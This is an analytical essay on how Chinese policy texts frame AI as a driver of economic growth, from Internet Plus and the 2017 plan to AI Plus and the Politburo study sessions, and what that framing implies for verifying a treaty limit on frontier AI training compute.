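# China's official view of AI as an engine of economic growth, and what it implies for verifying limits on AI training

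## Chinese policy documents, general-purpose technologies and the verification of AI limits

The Chinese government presents artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a technology to spread throughout the economy. Its programme for doing this is called AI Plus (人工智能+). In the governing document, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the State Council (China's cabinet) tells provinces and ministries to bring AI into industry, consumption, public services and government, and sets targets for how widely people should use it. The State Council also ties the programme to "new quality productive forces", Xi Jinping's 2023 term for growth that comes from innovation and higher productivity rather than from more labour and capital.

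Much of the American debate instead assumes a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, in which the winner may gain a decisive advantage. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, drew this contrast in DigiChina's *Forum*, a 2025 collection of specialist comments on Chinese AI policy. On her reading, China thinks it can win its competition with the United States through AI adoption.

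This difference could matter for arms control. If the two countries negotiated a limit on frontier training, the large computing runs that produce the most capable models of their time, each would worry that the other was secretly training something stronger. A government that expects a secret model to decide the contest between them would want to be nearly certain of catching a violation. One that expects the benefits of AI to come from years of use in factories and hospitals seems to have less to lose from a single hidden training run, so it might accept looser checks. Whether China would need less assurance than the United States therefore depends on what Chinese leaders believe, which outsiders have to infer from official texts that carry very different weight.

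### Which texts carry weight

The Communist Party sets the direction of policy and the state fills in the details, according to *Read the CCP's policy priorities* (2025) by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. The ranking below is approximate, since a short remark by Xi can outweigh a long ministry plan.

| Text | Issued by | What it binds | What it signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolutions and decisions | Party Central Committee, at a plenum | Party members, and through them the state | Direction for five years or more |
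| Politburo readouts | Xinhua, the state news agency, for the top two dozen leaders | Nobody in law | What the leadership wants officials to attend to |
| Five-year plan | National People's Congress, the legislature | Government bodies, after adoption | Priorities across all policy fields |
| Government work report | The premier, each March | Ministries, politically, for the year | Near-term tasks |
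| State Council opinions | The cabinet | Provinces and ministries, with wide discretion | A general line to turn into local policy |
| Ministry plans | Single ministries or groups of them | The ministry's own field | Timetables and metrics |
| Foreign ministry statements | Diplomats | Nothing at home | The position China will defend abroad |
| State media, think tanks | Editors and scholars | Nothing | Ideas in favour, or ideas on trial |

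Politburo readouts need the most care. The Politburo publishes only summaries of its meetings, not minutes. Some cover meetings at which the leaders make decisions, and others cover study sessions. According to a translator's note in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), an outside expert lectures the leaders on one subject roughly every six weeks, and Xi gives a speech. In CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), another translation of the same readout, the editors claim only that the choice of topic "can signal" what the leadership considers important.

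A signal can still affect how governments spend money. In April 2023 a readout of a Politburo meeting included one sentence on attaching importance to general AI. The sentence did not oblige the Beijing city government to act, but Heide recounts in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that within weeks the city had published plans to pool and subsidise computing power for developers of large models, gather training data for them and support research on algorithms.

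The State Council issued AI Plus as "opinions", a type of document with less authority than the State Council's name might suggest. The official rules on document types, available in Chinese as CECC's *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, reserve "resolutions" for major decisions adopted at a meeting and "orders" for promulgating regulations or imposing major compulsory measures. Opinions offer views and proposed solutions on important issues. Patel (2026), in *Q&A*, an explainer on Chinese energy policy, describes them as not strictly binding, with a force that depends on who signs them.

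Her example of a firmer commitment comes from energy policy. In April 2026 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued non-binding opinions on saving energy and cutting carbon. A binding document followed a day later, with 14 indicators for grading provinces. A province that misses any one of the five main indicators is rated "unsatisfactory". A similar scorecard for AI adoption would be better evidence that it is a priority than another set of opinions. The line between binding and non-binding documents is blurry, though, because the energy opinions also included a threat to suspend the authority of badly lagging regions to evaluate projects.

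In *国务院办公厅关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知* (2018), a notice on drafting administrative documents, the State Council General Office forbade agencies to create licences or penalties through documents that rank below laws, regulations and formal rules. This limits what ministry plans can do, but they can add detail. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives an early AI example, a three-year plan in which the industry ministry set concrete metrics for part of the State Council's much broader 2017 AI plan.

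Five-year plans become final and legally binding only when the National People's Congress adopts them, as Pekingnology's *Select translations of the 14th FYP (2021-2025) and Objectives through 2035* notes. The Congress approved the current plan, the fifteenth, in March 2026, according to *China Bulletin* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. But legal force means little where the wording is loose. The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quotes the plan's line on general AI, which tells officials to "explore" paths for developing it, and it is hard to see how anyone could breach that instruction.

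MERICS sensibly suggests identifying priorities by looking for themes that recur across key meetings, official documents and leaders' statements within a limited period. By that rule, applying AI is clearly a priority. But repetition doesn't show what leaders believe about AI's potential, which is what matters for verification. Leaders who privately thought that AI might prove decisive would have little reason to announce it. The April 2025 readout did not mention AGI, large language models or superintelligence, but Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded in DigiChina's forum only that the leadership did not want to centre them, at least before an external audience.

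### Ding's argument about diffusion

The theory behind the relaxed view of frontier models comes from economic history. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that many sectors can use and that raises productivity through wide adoption. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that spreading such technologies through the economy, called diffusion, matters much more to the rise of great powers than inventing them first.

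Ding argues that the advantage from a general-purpose technology goes to the country that best adopts it across many industries, wherever it was invented. Such a technology does little until firms in those industries have redesigned their work around it, which takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. He is arguing against the theory of leading sectors, in which a country makes the key inventions, its firms dominate a new and fast-growing industry, and the profits of that early monopoly turn into national power. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, Wellisz (2024) summarizes the claim as one about long-run growth through adoption across many sectors.

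In an interview, ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding credits Britain's success in the industrial revolution to the gradual spread of iron machine-making and mechanisation through its whole economy, which France and the Netherlands did not match. Histories often focus instead on cotton textiles, the new industry that grew fastest. Ding's American case covers steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles. According to a *New Yorker* review quoted on the publisher's page for his *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in those four industries, but the United States still became the leading economy.

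A country that broke the limits with a secret training run would gain an invention, which on Ding's account matters less than spreading it through the economy. To turn the model into growth, the country would have to get thousands of firms to use it. That takes years and is hard to hide, and the other side could use the time to catch up.

Relying on the theory here has two problems. First, it explains economic rise over decades, but a model that was very good at breaking into computer networks or speeding up AI research could matter long before it was widely used anywhere. Second, Ding does not think diffusion favours China. He told The Wire China that the United States is better at spreading key technologies. A Chinese planner who believed him would worry most about American adoption, which a limit on training would not restrict. That planner would have less need of strict checks but also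 less reason to want the agreement.

Analysts differ on whether Chinese planners think in Ding's terms. In *China's Next Technology Push*, analysts at the German Marshall Fund interpret the new five-year plan as treating AI as a general-purpose technology instead of focusing only on the frontier. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, writes that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes frontier breakthroughs and broad deployment as inseparable parts of one strategy. If Jamestown is right, official enthusiasm for diffusion is not evidence that Beijing is indifferent to the frontier.

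### Two terms that English splits

Part of this disagreement comes from one phrase, 通用人工智能, which combines the words for "general-use" and "artificial intelligence". Some English translations use "AGI", which suggests machines that equal people, and others use "general-purpose AI", which could describe any versatile chatbot. When the Politburo used the phrase in April 2023, the South China Morning Post wrote "AGI" in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, while Heide preferred "general artificial intelligence".

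Specialists disagree about whether the Chinese term should be translated as "general purpose AI" or "AGI". CSET's translation of Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview with a leading AI scientist at Peking University, uses "general purpose AI". According to a note in the translation, Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system rather than one resembling human cognition. The note cites work by William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at CSET for a fuller discussion. But in Kuo's interview *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, Hannas and Chang report, based on thousands of Chinese documents, that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They also trace the Chinese phrase to Pei Wang, a researcher who proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as AGI.

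Context is usually a better guide to the Chinese term's meaning than a dictionary. In the same interview that carries the cautious note, Zhu describes wanting a system that can complete unlimited tasks, notice what needs doing and act on its own values, which is close to AGI by any common definition. In 2023 the state-run *Economic Daily*, cited by Heide, explained the Politburo's phrase as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which is also more than a versatile tool. Neither passage shows that the Politburo had such a system in mind, but the phrase "general-purpose AI" in an English translation does not prove that the author had modest aims.

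The second term is 安全, which covers both "safety" and "security". In 2018 the DigiChina translators used "secure, reliable, and controllable" for Xi's standard formula for AI, while CSET's version of the 2025 readout uses "safety". The DigiChina editors note that no single English word fits every context. In English, "safety" suggests a model that harms people or escapes control, while "security" suggests spies, sabotage or unrest, and the two often fall to different ministries. Beijing's city measures of 2023 cover both, calling for security assessments of models that could mobilise public opinion and encouraging research on aligning models with human intentions. So when Chinese and American diplomats both endorse "AI safety", they may have agreed on less than the English text implies.

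### What a limit would restrict, and what inspectors could check

An agreement to limit frontier training would most likely restrict compute, the processing power used to build a model, because compute is easier to measure than intelligence. The parties might, for example, forbid any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Suppose a modern AI chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ten thousand such chips perform 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach the limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling and networking, the run needs about 14 megawatts.

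Those numbers suggest what one party could check to verify that another is keeping the agreement. Inspectors could count chips, using sales records and serial numbers. They could find data centres by satellite and visit them, or meter the electricity they use. They could also ask for the developer's training records and repeat a small part of the run to see whether the records are genuine.

Developers can get around each of these checks. Smuggled chips don't appear in sales records. A draw of fourteen megawatts is easy to hide in a large data centre doing permitted work, since the same chips both train models and answer users' questions. A developer can split a run across sites or rent machines in a third country. Better algorithms produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, needs far less compute.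 USCC staff note accusations that the Chinese companies Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have done this on a large scale. Zhu's preferred route to general AI, which he calls "small data, big tasks", would also stay under a compute limit if it worked.

No check is certain, so negotiators argue about the detection probability, the chance that a violation is discovered in time to respond to it. In a hypothetical example, a country declares 50 data centres, one of which hosts an illegal training run, and inspectors visit ten chosen at random. If a visit to that site reveals the run half the time, the chance that inspections catch it is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. In the same example, power metering has a 40% chance of catching the run and ordinary intelligence work has a 30% chance. If the three methods are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38%, so the chance that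 at least one detects it is about 62%.

But if the cheat uses an undeclared site, the visits and meters contribute nothing and the figure falls back to 30%. Evidence that arrives after the model is finished may also be of little use, because people can copy a trained model in hours.

Whether a 62% or 30% chance of detection is enough depends on the state. Each state's required detection probability is the lowest at which it would still find the agreement worth joining, and this minimum rises with the damage the state expects from undetected cheating. A state that takes the growth-centred view would expect less damage, so it would accept a lower probability.

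It would have no such effect on a state's willingness to open its own sites. These attitudes are separate, and governments often combine them in odd ways. In the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the Soviet Union, which feared espionage, would accept no more than three on-site inspections a year, while the United States insisted on seven. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

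China has reasons to keep inspectors away, whatever its leaders think of AGI. In the 2025 readout, Xi called for an "autonomously controllable" system of chips and software and admitted to weaknesses in core technologies. A foreign team that counted the chips in Chinese data centres would learn how much China still depends on foreign chips, and perhaps which of those chips had entered the country despite American export controls.

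Arms agreements between rivals usually give each side the same rights of inspection, which makes Chinese preferences hard to infer. A Chinese negotiator who asked for light checks might be relaxed about what American laboratories are training, or might be worried about it but even more reluctant to have foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres.

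## AI in economic planning from 2015 to 2024

AI Plus takes its name and much of its method from Internet Plus (互联网+), a programme Premier Li Keqiang announced in his government work report of March 2015. Much of the official language that now sounds like a response to large language models is older than those models, so it is limited evidence of how the leadership views them.

### Internet Plus

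After Li's speech, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, drafted the policy with the industry and finance ministries, the internet regulator and other bodies, ten departments in all. Lin Nianxiu, a deputy head of the NDRC, described the drafting to reporters at a briefing held by the State Council (2015) that June. According to China Daily's *China unveils 'Internet Plus' action plan to fuel growth* (2015), the cabinet had approved the text two days earlier, and it published the plan on 4 July, four months after the speech.

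Internet Plus took the form of opinions, as AI Plus did ten years later. *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the “Internet Plus” Plan* (2015) is DigiChina's English version. The State Council believed the internet had spread further among Chinese consumers than among producers, and it wanted factories and farms to catch up. It blamed the gap on traditional firms that lacked the skills to use the internet, internet companies that understood little about traditional industries, rules that got in the way of new business models, and a severe shortage of people who knew both the internet and traditional industry.

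The State Council then listed eleven areas, including manufacturing, agriculture, energy, finance, logistics and transport. It named the ministries responsible for each area, and the first one listed took the lead. Farms were to try soil monitoring, automatic feeding and systems for tracing food from field to table. Logistics companies were to share data so that fewer lorries drove empty, and power companies were to use data to predict breakdowns.

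Few of these requests were binding. The State Council relied mostly on removing obstacles and offering money. It promised "negative lists", which let companies enter any field not listed as closed to them. It also promised central funds for large projects, more government purchases of cloud computing, and a way for internet firms that were not yet profitable to go public. Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, and other special zones were to try out policies first. Provinces wrote their own plans but were warned against blind construction and duplicate investment. An interdepartmental conference led by the NDRC was to settle disputes.

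The Internet Plus goals contained no numbers and were so vague that officials could hardly have failed to meet them. Internet-based businesses were to become a new driver of growth by 2018, and an "Internet Plus" industrial system was to be basically complete by 2025.

The method also had a drawback. In 2015 the State Council encouraged online lending, among other things, provided that companies obeyed the law. Thousands of peer-to-peer lending platforms operated in China around that time, many of them badly run or fraudulent. After a wave of defaults, none was still operating by the end of 2020. This is one reason to expect a "Plus" programme to produce a rush of local activity first and tighter regulation afterwards.

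AI was the last of the eleven areas on the list. The State Council wanted computing clusters for very large-scale deep learning, big collections of speech, images and maps for training, and wider use of AI in homes, cars, robots and security products. It also hoped to raise a few companies that would lead AI development worldwide. A three-year plan followed in 2016. CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* lists cultivating "new momentum for economic development" among the plan's purposes. The Chinese text sets a goal for 2018 of an AI market on the scale of 100 billion yuan.

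### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council issued a strategy specifically for AI, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Analysts often cite it as the start of China's bid to lead the world in AI, and also as proof that Beijing cares mainly about applications. The text, available in English in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), supports both readings.

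The economic argument was prominent in the State Council's AI development plan, which called AI a "new engine of economic development" that would rebuild production, distribution, exchange and consumption, the four parts into which Marx divided economic life. Citing the "new normal", the official name for slower growth after the boom years, the State Council concluded that China had to speed up the application of AI. It also said AI could ease the problems of population ageing and environmental limits through better medical care, pensions and city management. Wang Zhigang, then a vice minister of science and technology, presented the plan as a major step in the existing strategy of innovation-driven development, according to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017).

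The State Council listed international competition before the economy among its reasons for developing AI. It argued that developed countries were using AI to strengthen their competitiveness and national security, so China had to seize the initiative, which it planned to do in three steps.

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | Intended position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | In step with advanced levels worldwide |
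| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | World-leading in some technologies and applications |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | World-leading overall, and the main centre of AI innovation |

The 2025 target for the core industry was worth about $59 billion at the exchange rate used in Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017). The targets imply that the core industry grows about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and about 20% a year from 2025 to 2030, while related industries grow about 38% and then 15% a year. The State Council did not define either category, which matters most for related industries. If a carmaker adds driver assistance to its cars, officials could count the software, the cars, or the carmaker's whole output.

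These are also targets for what AI companies sell, so meeting them would not show whether hospitals or small factories used AI well. They fit the theory of leading sectors better than they fit Ding's theory of diffusion, and the State Council listed a first-mover advantage among the plan's purposes.

The plan has very little on general AI. The phrase 通用人工智能, later much debated, occurs once in the State Council's Chinese text, in a box listing topics for basic research. The topic is data-driven mathematical models and theories, and it is grammatically unclear whether "general" describes the AI or the models. DigiChina's translators wrote "common AI data models". Elsewhere, the research programme more ambitiously describes hybrid human-machine systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Matching human intelligence was therefore part of Chinese planning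 by 2017, but as one research goal among dozens, alongside brain-inspired chips and quantum computing.

Spending was also modest. In a staged debate about China's ambitions that ChinaTalk published in 2025, the sceptic says spending on the plan's AI "megaproject" was only $300 million and describes it as a way to fund dozens of small research projects.

The State Council's plan gives far more space to national security than to general AI. The Council wanted AI to support military command, war-gaming and defence equipment, and it wanted civilian and military researchers to exchange results. It also expected AI to help police and officials maintain social stability, partly by promptly detecting changes in the mood of groups. The plan's research platforms, which include computing clusters for large-scale training, were to be open to joint military and civilian use. If officials followed this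 instruction, an arms-control inspector visiting a civilian data centre might also be inspecting a military one, and the army would have its own reasons to keep the inspector out.

The plan also covers safety, but mostly as something to work out later. China was to have initial AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI security by 2025. The State Council wanted regulators to focus on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the longer term. It also proposed international work on shared problems such as "robot alienation", which apparently means machines turning against or escaping their makers.

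Ministries repeated the economic language almost word for word. The industry ministry called AI a new engine for making China a manufacturing power and said that progress in AI speeds up progress in other technologies. In April 2018 the Education Ministry told universities that AI was a new engine of economic development and an accelerator of social development. Xi took up similar themes that October, when the Politburo held its first study session on AI. This repetition may show only that officials had learned the standard wording.

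### One sentence in April 2023

The Politburo's meeting of 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, was a regular review of the economy. The readout dealt mainly with weak demand, employment, property and local government debt. The sentence on general artificial intelligence (通用人工智能) came after a passage on electric cars and charging points. In that sentence, the Politburo also asked officials to foster an ecosystem for innovation and guard against risks.

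In the ChinaTalk debate, the side arguing that Beijing is racing to AGI makes a reasonable case. This was the first time the top leaders had used the term. AGI was widely discussed in the technology industry that spring, so the leaders' discussion would surely have touched on machines with human-level intelligence.

A sceptic would point to what followed the meeting. A couple of months later, an opinion article in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, cited the meeting and explained general AI as AI that can do many tasks rather than one, adding that it was still at an early stage. The industry ministry then included general AI in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described were to build data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025.

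That last number is the most useful one in the debate because, with chips of the speed assumed earlier, a centre of that size would take about three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Nobody planning to train a frontier model would build one so slow. Funding for one ministry programme shows how the officials who had to act on the Politburo's sentence understood it, or at least what they were prepared to pay for, though it doesn't settle what the Politburo meant.

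The newspaper article is weaker evidence, because the *Economic Daily* gave the term a more ambitious meaning. Even if the details of the Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong initiatives are about health care, traffic and government services, as the sceptic argues, these local governments could also be interested in AGI.

The part of the April sentence about risk had consequences sooner. Baidu showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the public until months later, after the internet regulator had finished its rules on generative AI and approved the product. In July, the Politburo's next economic readout called for the "safe development" of AI and dropped the word "general". The April sentence looks like a quick reaction to ChatGPT by leaders who were mainly worried about growth. They may have had larger systems in mind, but they did not start a national project to build one.

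### New quality productive forces

That September, Xi Jinping introduced the phrase "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力) on a visit to Heilongjiang, a northeastern province with old heavy industries and a shrinking population. At a meeting in Harbin, he told officials to form these forces faster by developing new energy, new materials, advanced manufacturing and electronic information, along with the industries of the future. He did not name AI. In December, the Central Economic Work Conference, which sets economic policy for the coming year, adopted the phrase and called separately for faster AI development.

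Xi gave the fullest definition of new quality productive forces at a Politburo study session on 31 January 2024. He described them as advanced productive forces that are led by innovation and break away from traditional ways of growing the economy. He said they come from revolutionary breakthroughs in technology, new ways of allocating inputs such as labour and capital, and deep industrial upgrading. Their core marker, he said, is a large rise in total factor productivity.

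The vocabulary is Marxist. For Marx, the productive forces are the workers, skills, tools and materials a society uses to make things. The relations of production are the social arrangements around this activity, such as who owns the tools and how people divide the product. Marx argued that as the productive forces grow, the old relations begin to hold them back, and that this conflict leads to revolution. The Party accepts that the conflict arises but holds that the government can resolve it by reforming the relations of production in time.

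In Xi's speech, the new productive forces are better-trained workers, more advanced equipment, new kinds of material, and better combinations of the three. In an AI-equipped factory, the workers might be technicians, the equipment might be robots, and the material might be the data that the machines process. The new relations of production are mostly what a Western government would call economic policy, such as rules for markets and data, the funding of science, and the training and pay of skilled people. When Xi told officials that relations of production must suit the new productive forces, he was giving a theoretical reason for changing those policies.

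Total factor productivity comes from a different tradition. Economists use it in growth accounting, a method associated with the American economist Robert Solow, for the part of growth that more capital and more labour cannot explain. In its simplest form,

growth of output = growth of productivity + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour,

where α is the share of capital in national income. Suppose that α is one half. In a boom, capital grows by 8% a year, the workforce is constant and productivity grows by 1%, so output grows by 1 + 4 + 0 = 5%. Then a housing slump cuts the growth of capital to 5%, and ageing shrinks the workforce by 0.5% a year. Output now grows by 1 + 2.5 − 0.25 = 3.25%. To get back to 5%, productivity would have to grow by 2.75% a year, almost three times as fast as before.

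The numbers above are invented, but China does face the problem they illustrate. Its growth had depended on construction for years, and property investment fell by almost a tenth in 2023. Two days before the study session, a Hong Kong court ordered the liquidation of Evergrande, once among China's largest developers. The population fell by about two million in 2023, and more than a fifth of those remaining were 60 or older. A government facing these trends has to look to productivity for growth, almost regardless of what it believes about AI.

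The third problem was dependence on foreign technology. In 2017 the State Council admitted a gap in high-end chips, and in October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. This part of the concept has less to do with growth accounting. Replacing an imported chip with a worse domestic one may even lower a factory's measured productivity, but it makes the country less exposed to further controls. The term "new quality productive forces" covers both productivity growth and self-reliance, so officials do not always have to say which they are pursuing.

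The same accounting shows why a planner might care more about the spread of AI than about the best model. Suppose AI makes a firm that uses it 10% more productive, and over ten years the firms using it grow from 5% to 50% of the economy. National productivity then rises by about 4.5%, or 0.44% a year. If instead a better model raises the gain from 10% to 15% but use stays at 5% of the economy, national productivity rises by only 0.25% in total. But 0.44 points a year is just a quarter of the 1.75 points missing in the example above, so even very wide adoption would not make up for the housing slump and ageing. The comparison also assumes that a better model only helps each user a bit more. If it could do scientific research by itself, new discoveries might raise productivity even in firms that never used it, and the planner could then care more about having the best model.

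Many economists thought the whole programme addressed the wrong problem. They believed China was short of household spending, and that producing more and better goods would add to overcapacity and push the surplus into exports. Trading partners made the same complaint in 2024 about electric cars, batteries and solar panels. This criticism applies less to AI Plus, since a hospital or school that uses AI does not add to the supply of exports, but AI Plus does not raise household incomes either.

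### AI Plus and the Third Plenum

On 5 March 2024 Premier Li Qiang presented the government work report to the National People's Congress. The first task it set for the year was to modernise industry and speed up the development of new quality productive forces. In a passage on the digital economy under that task, Li promised to deepen the research and use of big data and AI and to launch an "AI Plus" initiative. He did not define the initiative or give it targets or a timetable.

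The State Council had already used the label "人工智能+" in its 2017 plan, for university training that would combine AI with economics, law and other subjects. Officials also knew from Internet Plus in 2015 what a "Plus" programme looked like, and many local governments announced AI Plus projects before the central government had told them what the term covered. The full opinions on AI Plus took 17 months to appear, compared with four for Internet Plus. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate jokes that AI Plus means AI plus anything except AGI. That is a fair description of the work report, which was about industries and digital services.

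On the same day, Xi told delegates from Jiangsu, a rich manufacturing province, to develop new quality productive forces according to local conditions, to avoid bubbles and not to abandon traditional industries. The State Council had given the provinces a similar warning about Internet Plus. Leaders seem to regard overinvestment as the usual problem with such campaigns.

In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, which traditionally deals with economic reform. The plenum gave the concept of new quality productive forces the Party's highest form of approval. Its decision repeated the January language, calling for relations of production better suited to these forces and for a large increase in total factor productivity.

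The same decision includes a short instruction to establish a safety supervision system for AI. The word for supervision, 监管, implies regulators with powers over companies, and 安全, translated here as safety, also covers security. The instruction appears in a paragraph on public safety, after items on industrial accidents, food and drugs, and biosecurity, and directly after a call for stronger cybersecurity. Separate passages include instructions to improve policies for AI as a strategic industry and to improve the management of generative AI.

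The placement suggests that the Central Committee saw AI more as a hazard for the state to manage, like a chemical plant, than as a matter of online speech, which the passage on generative AI covers. It does not show how large the committee thought the hazard was. The decision gives officials until 2029 to complete its reforms.

A working domestic supervision system could make an international agreement easier to check. If Chinese regulators already required developers to register large training runs and keep records, foreign inspectors would at least have documents to request. But Beijing could build such a system without giving outsiders access to it.

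### What changed in ten years

Throughout the period, officials promoted these technologies with much the same argument, that growth from construction and cheap labour was running out and a new technology could replace it. The administrative process also changed little. A premier announced a slogan, the State Council issued policy opinions based on it, and provinces competed to carry them out. In its AI Plus opinions of August 2025, the State Council promised a leap in productive forces and deep changes in the relations of production, and official guidelines of October 2026 still use Xi's phrase.

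The clearest change was in how officials measured success. The main figures in 2017 were for the AI industry's sales, while the 2025 opinions set targets for AI use, so Beijing began measuring success by diffusion only recently. China's access to foreign technology also declined. The 2017 plan encouraged Chinese firms to buy AI companies abroad and invited foreign companies to open laboratories in China. By 2024 American controls had made such exchanges much harder, and self-reliance had become part of the case for growth.

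Defence became less visible in AI planning. The State Council's 2017 plan had a section on it, but the six areas in the 2025 opinions are science and technology, industry, consumption, well-being, governance and global cooperation. Between the two documents, American officials had used China's military-civilian policy to justify sanctions, which gave Beijing good reason to stop publicising it. The absence of defence from a civilian document is therefore weak evidence of what the army was doing.

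The age of the growth language has mixed implications for verification. Beijing probably did not invent the economic view recently to reassure foreigners, because ministries were telling Chinese universities and manufacturers the same thing in 2018. But the ministries settled on that view when the AI they knew best recognised faces and speech. Officials may have kept repeating it because the leadership considered much more powerful systems and still thought adoption mattered most, or because nobody had a reason to change a familiar phrase.

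## The Politburo study sessions of 2018 and 2025

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT came out between them, so comparing the readouts shows roughly how much large language models changed what the leaders tell their officials. The message changed less than one might expect, since the demand for research breakthroughs and most of the growth language were already there in 2018. Xi's additions in 2025 were mainly about chips, risk and China's role abroad.

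### How a session comes about

The Party's Central Policy Research Office chooses the topics, apparently with the general secretary's final approval, according to *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), a background brief from the National University of Singapore. A session usually has 80 minutes of lectures, 30 minutes of questions and discussion, and 10 minutes of closing remarks, normally by the general secretary.

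China Daily (2011) reported that the Central Committee's General Office sends universities and institutes an invitation with an assigned topic three to six months before a study session. Each institution then nominates a speaker and forms a team to help. If that timetable still holds, the General Office commissioned the April 2025 lecture between late October 2024 and late January 2025. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released the two models that made it famous in late December 2024 and on 20 January 2025. The leadership may therefore have chosen AI as the topic before the excitement over DeepSeek began, although it probably affected what Xi said.

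Under Xi, officials give many of the lectures that scholars used to give. China Daily reported that the heads of the central bank and of the banking and securities regulators lectured at a 2017 session on financial security. Other sessions have no lecturer. According to a table of the sessions on People's Daily Online, Politburo members prepared on their own for the January 2024 session on high-quality development, where Xi defined new quality productive forces. University professors, however, gave both of the lectures on AI.

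Outsiders don't know what the professors told the Politburo. The Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* explains that lecturers often end with "work recommendations", but Xinhua reported only that the two men had made suggestions. The Standing Committee of China's legislature also heard a lecture on AI in 2018, and an English text of that lecture is available as Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

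In *Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (2007), Yiyi Lu argued that the sessions send signals to lower officials, build consensus at the top and improve the leaders' image, as well as informing the leaders. The signals reach as far down as universities. In May 2025 the Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) made the AI readout compulsory reading for staff and students, along with eleven other texts, and listed an article on Xi's AI thought by Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, as optional.

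A readout's omissions are especially weak evidence of what the leaders expect AI to become. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the leaders take AGI seriously. Leaders who do might leave it out of a readout 80% of the time, and leaders who don't might leave it out 95% of the time. After reading a text that never mentions AGI, the observer should lower the probability to about 46%. The percentages are guesses, but the shift will be small whenever both kinds of leader would usually leave AGI out.

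The Party journal *Qiushi* sometimes prints part of Xi's speech later. It did so three months after a 2021 session, and the text is available as DigiChina's *Xi Jinping's Speech to the Politburo Study Session on the Digital Economy* (2022). The printed speech is closer to Xi's own words than a news agency's summary, but it has also been edited.

### October 2018

Gao, a professor at Peking University, sat on the expert committee that advised the government on carrying out its 2017 AI plan. He spoke about the current state of AI and where it was heading. Xi then called AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, according to DigiChina's translation of the readout. AI was supposed to pull other industries along, as the goose at the front of a formation does for the others.

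Much of the speech was about growth. Xi said that China was moving from high-speed growth to "high-quality development" and urgently needed innovations such as AI to help with the shift. He wanted AI used in farming, manufacturing and services. He also called for higher total factor productivity, more than five years before he made it the core marker of new quality productive forces. He listed other uses for AI in schools, hospitals, housing, transport, care for the elderly and disabled, city management and policing.

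But Xi discussed research first. He called on scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier of AI. He wanted China to be in the front rank in theory, to hold the high ground in core technologies, and to keep those technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". He spoke four years before the main American controls on AI chips, but only months after Washington had nearly shut down ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, by cutting off its American parts.

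Xi discussed risk near the end, in a long passage on public services. He asked for more work to analyze and prevent potential risks, research on legal and ethical problems, and AI that was "secure, reliable, and controllable". There was nothing on international cooperation, and other countries were mentioned only as competitors.

Observers immediately disagreed about what the 2018 session meant. Cao (2018) reported it in China Daily as a story about economic growth, under the headline *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges*. Bishop (2018), who writes the newsletter Sinocism, thought Xi wanted China to dominate a technology that would give the winner massive economic, social and military advantages. The text reasonably supports both readings. Bishop also noted that the Politburo had met that day to discuss a worsening economy. The 2025 session also fell on the day of an economic meeting, but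 study sessions usually follow full Politburo meetings, so the timing is weak evidence of the sessions' purpose.

### The setting in April 2025

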